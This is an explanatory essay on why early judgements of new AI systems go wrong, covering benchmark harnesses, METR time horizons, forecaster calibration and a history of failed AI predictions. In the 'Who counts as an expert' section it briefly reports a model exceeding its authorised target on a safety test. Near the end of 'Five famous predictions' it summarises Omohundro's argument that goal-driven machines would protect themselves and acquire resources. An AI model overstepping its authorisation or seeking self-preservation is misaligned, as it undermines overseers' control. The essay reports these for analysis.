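# Why early judgements of new AI systems go wrong, and how to make better ones

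## What people claim when a new AI system comes out

When a company releases a new AI system, researchers, journalists, investors and amateurs start publishing views the same day on what it can do, whether the field is speeding up or stalling, and what will happen to jobs, science or safety. An early judgement is a claim of this sort made within weeks of a release. Many early judgements turn out wrong because they claim too much or too little, and people usually read them long before anyone can check them.

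An invented example shows the usual mixture of claims. On a Tuesday, a company releases a system called Larch. It announces that Larch scored 91% on a test of office tasks, compared with 89% for its previous model, and shows a video of Larch closing a small firm's monthly accounts. By Thursday, three commentators have responded. A podcast host says "this is general intelligence". A professor says that progress has stalled and that Larch still cannot reconcile a ledger with a missing invoice. A newspaper columnist says "this will replace accountants".

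The host, the professor and the columnist have made four kinds of claim: what the system can do (the host), what it cannot do (the professor, on the invoice), what it shows about the pace of progress (the professor, on the wall) and what it will change (the columnist). A system's capability is what it can do under stated conditions, and its significance is what it changes, whether that is the pace of progress, work, money, science or safety. Each kind of claim needs its own evidence, which can take anywhere from an afternoon to decades to become available.

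### What a system can do, and what it cannot

The easiest kind of claim to settle is that a system can do something. Someone runs the system on the task, records the conditions and shows the result. People usually measure broad abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, such as the office test on which Larch scored 91%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks evaluators to document the system version, the environment, the task, the success criteria and how they got the system to perform.

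The podcast host has supplied none of this, and "general intelligence" has no agreed test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and RAND researchers checked, lists about eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and related thresholds. Forecasts vary widely with the definition. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap is reasonable, since automating labour also takes deployment, but the host would still have to say which definition Larch meets.

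A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts (many researchers say "scaffold"). If Larch gets a calculator and a notepad in one test and neither in another, it has run in two harnesses. This difference mattered when OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and goals (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The comparison that spread set the 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6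 Sol, which had run in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had printed this comparison itself. The like-for-like jump, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still enormous, but it doesn't suggest that the benchmark is all but solved, as 99.9% does.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the effect of the harness under controlled conditions, running five models in three harnesses on general-assistant tasks such as web research and file reading. Changing the harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points on the harder tasks. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because this figure leaves out runs affected by a software defect (counting them as failures halves it) and the simplest harness also had a different web tool. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend less on their harness,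 but the results did not support this.

The professor's remark about the missing invoice is harder to settle than the host's, because when Larch fails, it may lack the ability or the tester may not have brought it out. Getting a model to show the best it can do is called elicitation. With Larch, it might mean asking for a written plan before the system touches the ledger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says nobody knows when to stop, since there is always another way to improve a model's performance. A tester can therefore report only that Larch failed after a stated amount of effort.

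OpenAI gave an example in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, its researchers switched to a harness that retains the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but Sol solved all six with the new harness. OpenAI was testing its own product in its own harness, so the tripled score is not a neutral measurement, but the result is enough to refute a claim that the model could not solve those levels.

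Claims that AI systems can't do something also go out of date. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. It was fair to conclude that GPT-5.5 hardly ever learns these games, but the broader claim that AI models cannot learn unfamiliar games was false by September at the latest.

Developers publish their own scores on launch day, and ARC Prize published its figures for Astra the day it launched. Other independent tests take longer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one of its main evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. It has to connect the model, choose a harness, make about a thousand runs and check them for cheating. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR posted a figure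 15 days later. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR posted a figure 77 days later.

### What a release shows about pace, and what it will change

"Progress has hit a wall" is a claim about a trend, and one release provides only one data point. Testing the claim requires comparable measurements of many systems over time and a baseline, which is the result one would expect from past data alone. Larch's rise from 89% to 91% is poor evidence of a wall because the test stops at 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. The same problem affects MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Sarma and colleagues recount that many leading models have since bunched in the high 80s. These models may have converged in ability, or their scores may be too close to the test's maximum to show the differences between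 them.

Researchers therefore want a scale with a higher ceiling, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed one called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. If Larch has a 50% time horizon of two hours, it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours measure how hard the task is, and the system itself usually finishes much sooner. The success rate is an average, and results can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

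A single measurement is also imprecise. METR (2026), a note by one of the measure's main authors, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. In January 2026 METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, so a factor of two equals about four months of progress. Measurement error alone could make a model appear four months ahead of or behind the trend, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise. METR's estimate of the doubling time had been 165 days until it enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the models. Showing that the pace has changed probably requires testing several releases with the same version of the measure, which means waiting most of a year.

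The columnist's claim about accountants takes the longest to settle. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when companies build it into their products and routines, and when productivity or employment measurably shifts. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. That lag may not apply to software, which spreads through the internet almost at once. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up is much easier than reorganising an accounts department.

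Settling the columnist's claim would take several years of figures on accountants' jobs and pay, compared with those for similar occupations that use Larch less. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* points out that even after the effects appear, researchers need time to collect and analyse the data. An uplift study gives a partial answer sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a comparison of how people perform a task with an AI system and without it. A researcher could have twenty bookkeepers work with Larch and twenty without it, and get results in weeks. The results would show whether Larch speeds up bookkeeping, but not whether firms will employ fewer bookkeepers. That depends partly on reliability, because METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

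### Expecting the wrong thing, and being too sure of it

People arguing about AI hype often confuse two errors. An error of direction is expecting too much or too little progress, such as predicting an ability too early or still placing it in the future after it has arrived. Overconfidence is being too certain in either direction, by giving probabilities too close to 0 or 100% or ranges that are too narrow.

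Telling them apart requires a claim precise enough to check. A forecast is a statement about something not yet known, best given with a probability and a date, such as "there is a 70% chance that Larch's maker releases a successor by 30 June". Resolution means settling a forecast as true or false by a rule stated in advance, such as "yes, if paying customers can use the successor on that date". Fixing the rule early also helps against hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen.

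Suppose that in the week of Larch's release, four people forecast the best score any AI system will reach on a new ledger test by the end of 2027, measured in the test publisher's own harness. The best score turns out to be 84%. The last column shows each person's record on 40 earlier forecasts made at the same probability. All the numbers are invented.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Direction, given 84% | Earlier record |
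| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic | 3% chance of 80% or more | Expected too little | Gave 3% to 40 events; 9 happened |
| Enthusiast | 97% chance of 95% or more | Expected too much | Gave 97% to 40 events; 27 happened |
| Lucky enthusiast | 95% chance of 80% or more | Right | Gave 95% to 40 events; 28 happened |
| Careful forecaster | 20% chance of 80% or more | Expected too little | Gave 20% to 40 events; 8 happened |

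The sceptic and the enthusiast are both overconfident, in opposite directions. Events that the sceptic all but rules out happen more than one time in five. The enthusiast got this question right by luck, but what she calls 95% certain happens only 70% of the time. The careful forecaster got it wrong, but she had put the chance of that at one in five, and over 40 forecasts she was wrong exactly that often. She and the sceptic both leaned towards "no" when the answer was "yes", so readers need their past records to tell which of them deserves a hearing next time.

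*Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025), following earlier work by Moore and Healy, distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence: overestimation (rating one's own performance too highly), overplacement (ranking oneself too high among others) and overprecision (excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate). The sceptic and both enthusiasts all show overprecision. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people judge AI-generated video, measures overprecision as certainty minus correctness, averaged over each person's judgements. The enthusiast in the table would score 0.97 minus 27/40, or about +0.30, and the careful forecaster would score zero. The study's participants averaged +0.012, which is close to perfect, but the standard deviation was 0.205. Some of that spread is presumably chance, but a group can look well calibrated on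 average even when some of its members are far too sure and others are not sure enough. The study also notes that its score cannot cleanly separate overprecision from overestimation.

### Who counts as an expert

Model builders have usually spent the most time with a new system, but they also sell it. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reported that on a new safety test it had designed, Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra 0%. Evaluators such as METR and ARC Prize test other organisations' systems, but they cannot cover everything. METR has listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models for which it had no time-horizon estimate.

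Academics in nearby fields know the work a system is supposed to do, such as accounting, medicine or law. Trained forecasters know how to turn a hunch into a probability, and the best of them, called superforecasters, have a measured record of accurate forecasts, usually on world events. Few people in either group know AI systems in detail. AI researchers know the systems but lack this other expertise, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count for more in predicting AGI.

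None of these credentials is a substitute for looking at the system. An armchair prediction is one made without testing the system or consulting measurements, and an expert can make one as easily as anyone else. Suppose an accounting professor predicts that Larch will fail at ledgers, without having used it or read any test of it. She knows better than most people what reconciling a ledger demands, but she can only guess whether Larch can do it, based on older systems or general views about machines. If she had read an evaluator's results first, hers would not be an armchair prediction, even if she had never used Larch herself.

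Academic papers can leave their readers in a similar position. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The typical paper tested a model that trailed the best one publicly available at the time. On a combined capability index, the gap was about 1.3 times that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date, so this estimate relies on guessed dates. Among the 746 papers in the analysis that did give one, the gap was about a third as large. Slightly over half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. *Frontier Lag* cautions that testing an older model doesn't make a conclusion false, and some of these conclusions may well hold for newer models. But a reader who applies them to this month's release is making a prediction about a model the papers didn't test.

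Experience alone does not cure overconfidence either. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reviews research on why experts are well calibrated in some occupations and not in others. Shanteau, one of the researchers it cites, found good calibration only among experts who receive consistent and detailed feedback on their error rates. Commentators on AI releases seldom get such feedback. Nobody will ask the podcast host how Larch turned out when he has a new system to discuss next month.

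## Seventy years of predictions that came too early or too late

Researchers have compared many older predictions about AI with what happened. The founders of the field expected a computer to become chess champion within ten years, and some of them expected machines to match most human thinking within a generation. Some critics made the opposite mistake and predicted limits that later programs passed. The usual lists of these failures also contain errors. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders, denied saying the most extreme line attributed to him, and one of the main conclusions of the best-known statistical study of AI predictions came from a misread spreadsheet column.

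### Too early

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program with J. C. Shaw that found proofs of mathematical theorems, made the most famous early forecast. On 14 November 1957, Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He also predicted that by then computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. The speech appeared in print as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), and the Conversable Economist blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of it.

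Chess is the only one of the four predictions with a clear test. The ten years ran out in November 1967, about thirty years before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Simon never said how important the theorem had to be or how many critics had to like the music, so people could argue about those predictions indefinitely.

Simon based his case on working programs, though he admitted that examples were "still very few". One program could tell the letter A from the letter O, one computer designed small electric motors, another played decent checkers, and several played rudimentary chess. He used these successes and the speed of recent research to predict the next ten years. Going from rudimentary chess to the championship took far more powerful computers, as Conversable Economist points out. Newell spent much of his later career on the "limitations and inflexibilities"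 of those first programs, according to a memoir in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997).

In a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon*, at least one contemporary says he read about Newell and Simon's chess program and laughed at the forecast because he knew too much about chess. His recollection is weak evidence of what he thought at the time, because it came long afterwards and puts the speech in the wrong year.

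In an even more famous line, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often credit it to his 1965 book, *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965). But Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, dates it to 1960. That puts the deadline at 1980, when machines still fell far short of the capability Simon predicted.

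In the sentences around it, Simon made a different claim, about who would actually do the work. He expected people to keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning those in which machines outdid them by the least. His examples were handling rough physical surroundings, solving unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. He called this forecast "some armchair analysis", yet it proved much more accurate than the line people usually quote. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, examined another essay that Simon published in 1960, on what the corporation of 1985 would look like, and judged that its predictions "hold up remarkably well". Langlois is a sympathetic judge, since he defends the same theory of work.

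I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, made a series of forecasts about machine intelligence, and his dates slipped over time. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would begin designing better machines and science would take off. By 1965 he would say only that a machine surpassing every human intellect was more likely than not before 2000. In 1970 he put it at 1994, give or take ten years. His two ranges were 17 and 20 years wide, and both ended without such a machine, so his forecasts were both too early and overconfident.

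Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell in the 1990s, long before any machine came close. Like Simon, he pointed to what programs could already do, such as play games and handle simple sentences. A 1982 *Fortune* article quoted by Muehlhauser called this reasoning the "first-step fallacy", which means treating success with a simple system as the first step towards a practical, intelligent one. The next step often failed because of the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies as the problem grows, so a method that works on a toy problem can be hopeless on a real one.

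The line that Minsky denied comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, which quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years", or by 1978 at the latest. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Darrach was certainly careless. He misspelled the name of the robot he described, credited it with abilities it never had and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky said afterwards that he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine was between four and four hundred years away. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for that dates from 1981, so it doesn't settle what Minsky thought in 1970. A list of Minsky's failed forecasts should therefore include the 1967 one but not this quotation.

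In the 2010s, people again went from a working demonstration to predicting a near date, this time for self-driving cars. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He reasoned that Tesla's cars already had the necessary hardware, so a software update could turn them all into taxis. Tesla carried no robotaxi passengers in 2020. When it opened a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, an employee still rode in each car. Waymo did offer a narrower form of the technology, opening driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020.

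In April 2024, Musk also guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. He named no test, so whether he was right is open to argument. But GPT-5.5, a leading model released after that deadline, hardly ever learned the games in ARC-AGI-3, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast.

### Too late

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic of AI. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research institute, recruited him to evaluate its AI programme under Newell and Simon, then released his scathing report over their objections. The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, citing a magazine piece of June 1966, reports him as saying that no computer could yet play a decent game of chess. Lists of failed predictions sometimes give a stronger version, in which he declared that computers would never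 play good chess. Dreyfus enjoyed telling how a ten-year-old had beaten the leading program. The milder remark described the machines of the day and set no date, but it was soon outdated. Dreyfus himself lost to Mac Hack, a program from MIT, in 1967.

Dreyfus also made a broader claim in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He divided intelligent activity into four kinds and argued that programmers could handle only two. Significant progress on the others, he argued, would require an entirely different sort of computer, for which the brain was the only model. Yet digital computers went on to beat every human at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014).

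How wrong Dreyfus was depends on what he meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often calls something impossible for a digital computer when the context shows that he means one running the symbolic, rule-based programs of the 1960s. He was largely right about those programs. But if he meant any digital computer, he mistook the limits of one programming method for the limits of the machine and did not foresee that researchers would change methods.

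Forecasts for Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, failed in a similar way. In the spring of 2014, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional player who had given it a four-stone head start. Coulom told *Wired* soon afterwards that a computer might need another ten years to win without a handicap, but said he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. Go programs had been improving steadily by playing out huge numbers of possible continuations, and ten years was a sensible estimate from that trend. AlphaGo added neural networks that had learned to recognise promising moves and positions from human games and from games it played against itself. Coulom's estimate was about eight years too long, but he gave no probability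 and plainly wasn't sure, so the error doesn't show that he was overconfident.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Stories like these can't show how predictions usually turn out. Armstrong and Sotala tried to find out in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone gave a range, or the year to which they gave a 50% probability.

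The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Even so, many predictions placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). A date that far ahead is close enough to matter, but the forecast won't be tested soon. Armstrong and Sotala also examined the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because, of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

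Armstrong and Sotala's most noticed conclusion was that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. The public data had no column recording who was an expert, but it had one recording how each person had reached the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Exactly 62 predictions carried that label, the same number as the supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the label had been misread as identifying experts.

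The label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, so the remaining 33 predictions mixed laypeople with experts who had offered a model or an argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. This overlap helps explain why the two groups looked alike, although the repeats made up only a little over a tenth of the data.

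Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by type of predictor, and Grace published his figures. They show what share of each group's predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and what share were for more than 75.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
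| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups' predictions clearly differ. People working on AGI chose the 10-to-25-year range twice as often as other AI researchers, and outsiders were the most likely to choose a very distant date. This doesn't show that any group is more accurate. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so they may have been optimistic before they became experts.

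The predictions still disagree after the correction, and that alone proves that many of them must be wrong by decades. They also still cluster, though less clearly. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) finds weak evidence for a peak around 20 years ahead and little evidence that a bias causes it. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had looked about as far ahead as the rest, with the same spread, and suspected that newer predictions shared the old errors. That inference is shaky. A 1960 forecast for 1980 and a 2005 forecast for 2025 both look 20 years ahead, but by 2012 only the older one could have failed.

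Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why such dates are hard to predict does not depend on the faulty column. They point out that forecasters of human-level AI get almost no feedback, because the event has not happened. They also distinguish grind, meaning problems that effort and money can solve, from insight, which needs a new idea. Project managers can predict grind fairly well, but nobody can say when a mathematician will prove a famous conjecture. Many forecasters expected human-level AI once computers matched the brain's processing power. That treats the problem as grind, and few of them showed that no new idea was necessary. Coulom's estimate for Go went wrong in a related way, because he judged the pace of grind correctly but researchers then found a new combination of ideas.

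### Five famous predictions

The 2014 paper came out before Grace found the error, so it repeats the mistaken claim about experts. Its main contribution is a study of five predictions, each of which Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge by what people knew at the time.

One early prediction came from the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where AI got its name. The organisers wanted ten people to spend two months working on how to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal the most reliable estimate available at the time, but very wrong. The organisers, who included Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had long experience of turning hard problems into simple models, and computers were already doing arithmetic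 that only highly skilled people could do. Nobody had yet noticed that tasks people find effortless, such as understanding a sentence, are often the hardest to program. "Very wrong" is a little harsh, since the organisers expected only an advance, but McCarthy, who instigated the workshop, said in 2006 that it had fallen short because AI was harder than he and his colleagues thought.

Dreyfus's predictions held up best. He described a cycle in which early success leads to lofty claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment, and he said the optimism of 1965 would end the same way. He also argued that programs would struggle with ambiguous language, and that computers work very differently from people, who rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise things. Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was often right for the right reasons, but they fault him for taking his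 conclusions too far, as when he wrote that researchers could do "nothing directly" towards building intelligent machines. They add that a reader in 1965 had good grounds to dismiss him, because he was an outsider contradicting the people who built the programs.

Kurzweil's predictions are the only ones of the five that can be scored. Armstrong and colleagues split the forecasts for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. They marked 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false and the rest impossible to classify. A second, less careful panel of volunteers marked 57% false or weakly false. Because many statements were quite specific, Armstrong and colleagues find the first panel's 42% impressive. Kurzweil's own side counted 102 out of 108 correct in one review and 127 out of 147 in another.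 His forecasts were decent, but his grading was too generous, which makes it hard for a forecaster to learn from mistakes.

The other two cases are arguments that gave no dates. In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in the language by following written rules. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Armstrong and colleagues draw three predictions from his intuitions and count two as correct, including one that rule-based AI would not succeed. They chose those predictions decades later, knowing what had happened, so the score is weak evidence of Searle's foresight. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine built for almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues find strong support for the claim that this could happen, but less for the claim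 that it very probably would.

### What a list of famous failures leaves out

Collecting only famous misses would make every forecaster look wrong. Dreyfus was likewise chosen as a case study because he was an outsider who turned out to be partly right. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, attacked AI in a book four years before Dreyfus did, and few people now cite it. Muehlhauser read its first four chapters and found the arguments poor. Taube seemed to argue that machines couldn't learn, then conceded that some programs had learned to play checkers. Anyone who concludes from Dreyfus that outsiders judge AI better than experts would have to count Taube too.

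Lists of old AI predictions also rarely include cautious views, because these don't make good stories. Most early AI papers contained no predictions about how fast the field would move. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Some press coverage was cautious too. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, dwelt on the "colossal job" that remained.

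Collections built by searching the literature have the same weakness on a larger scale. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from an edited version of Armstrong and Sotala's database and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s and one series of interviews. AI Impacts thinks such collections are biased towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and forecasts of early dates are more likely to be published. It estimates that choosing optimistic groups shifts the median date by around two decades, and that relying on voluntary statements instead of surveys shifts it by less than one. These estimates are rough, but the effects are large compared with a forecast of 20 years.

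A survey avoids part of the problem, because the researchers decide whom to ask before they know the answers. The earliest one Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that. Simon's and Minsky's optimism was therefore a minority view, at least by then. The fifty years ended in 2022, so unless one counts that year's language models as equal to an adult, about 59% of the respondents were too early and the rest were not wrong. The respondents erred in the same direction as the famous quotations, but far less dramatically.

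### General intelligence and specific tasks

Until a machine with general intelligence exists, a forecast of its date can be proved wrong only by being too early. Someone who predicted in 1970 that it would take until 2200 may turn out to be very wrong, but nobody can check that forecast yet. In 2012, 15 of the predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database had expired, all of them necessarily too early, and the other 80 were still open. This partly explains why people seem to expect general intelligence too early, as Good, Minsky and Musk did, even though they seem to expect specific tasks, such as Go, too late.

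The second half doesn't hold up. The chess forecast was about a specific task and was thirty years too early, and the robotaxi forecast has so far been too early as well. Many of Kurzweil's wrong predictions described particular technologies that still had not arrived two years after his deadline.

Whether a prediction came too early or too late seems to depend more on the forecaster's starting point than on the subject, though a dozen or so famous cases can only suggest this, not establish it. Simon and Minsky started from programs that did an easy version of the task and assumed that the rest would follow at the same speed. Dreyfus and Coulom started from the methods of their day and left no room for a new one. Shannon described this second mistake in 1963, in the same article in which he predicted that smarter machines were so far off. He wrote that people extend the past in a straight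 line, so they predict faster trains and dismiss the aeroplane as too fanciful.

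## Setting an expectation before judging the release

Whether a new AI system looks like a leap or a disappointment depends on what people expected. A line through past results gives an expectation that other people can check, although Shannon was right that extending a straight line can mislead. Many people instead base their expectations on the company's publicity, the version number or the model they used last. Partly because of these habits, commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Yet GPT-5's time horizon, as measured by METR, was almost exactly on the trend of past results.

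### What people compared GPT-5 with

OpenAI had itself raised expectations for GPT-5. Before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an image of the Death Star from *Star Wars*, and at the launch he said that using the model was like talking to a PhD-level expert in any field. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recounts in *GPT-5* that users posted the model's mistakes within hours, and that on the prediction market Polymarket, the chance that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. Krietzberg (2025), in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, quotes an AI researcher who called the model a disappointment only "relative to what people were expecting".

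The name GPT-5 inflated expectations as much as the publicity did. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been far better than the model before, so people expected another leap. But a company can give a model any number it likes. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argues that nobody should have expected a leap, because GPT-5 was not a significantly bigger model, and that OpenAI would once have given such a refinement a name like GPT-4.5. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* suggests that OpenAI could have used the name GPT-5 for o3, which it announced in December 2024. o3 was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, and it set records on hard mathematics, programming and science tests. If OpenAI had done this, people would have had the same models on the same dates, but the August release would probably have seemed like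 a routine update.

Comparing a release with the latest rival causes a different problem, because too little time separates the two for much progress to show. Marcus wrote that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier. At METR's long-run pace, time horizons grow by about 11% in a month, which is far too little for a user to notice or for METR to measure. People had compared GPT-4, by contrast, with GPT-3, which had come out 34 months before it.

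Comparing each generation with the previous one gives a very different result. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Obsolete, working from similar figures, concedes that this suggests a relative slowdown. But the 36-fold gain took 34 months, a doubling every 6.6 months, and the 25-fold gain took 29 months, a doubling every 6.2 months, so on this measure the pace had not slowed.

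### The case for a stall

Some people who thought progress had stalled had a better argument than disappointment, based on how companies had been improving their models. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport attributes the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to pre-training bigger models on more text. After GPT-4, he writes, companies kept scaling up but gained less and less from it. Around autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, which refines a pre-trained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to tuning it. Post-training raises scores on specific benchmarks, but he doubts that it can produce the large general gains that company leaders had promised.

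If Newport is right, past results become a worse guide, because they came from a method that no longer works as well. Marcus made a related point in Fortune (2025), six months before GPT-5. He argued that "scaling laws", the regular improvement researchers have seen as models and training runs grow, are only observations and may stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did.

The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, accepts part of this. He thinks pre-training lost momentum in 2024 and 2025, but he lists three other ways to improve a model: training it further on problems with known solutions, letting it compute for longer before it answers, and giving it better tools. Progress continued while companies switched to these methods. He also thinks GPT-5 reveals little about pre-training. He guesses from its speed that OpenAI built it on a smaller model than the earlier GPT-4.5,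 which had disappointed many people. OpenAI may have chosen a smaller model to make GPT-5 faster, or because it found that the extra size improved results too little. Only the second explanation would support Newport, and outsiders couldn't tell which was true.

Marcus's verdict on GPT-5 was narrower than many headlines. He granted that it might be "a moderate quantitative improvement", but it still broke the rules of chess, misread images and made things up. He defines hitting a wall as making real progress on some abilities and none on others. A rising time horizon can't refute that claim, and almost any model that improves while repeating some old mistakes would confirm it, so we can't learn much from it about the overall pace of progress.

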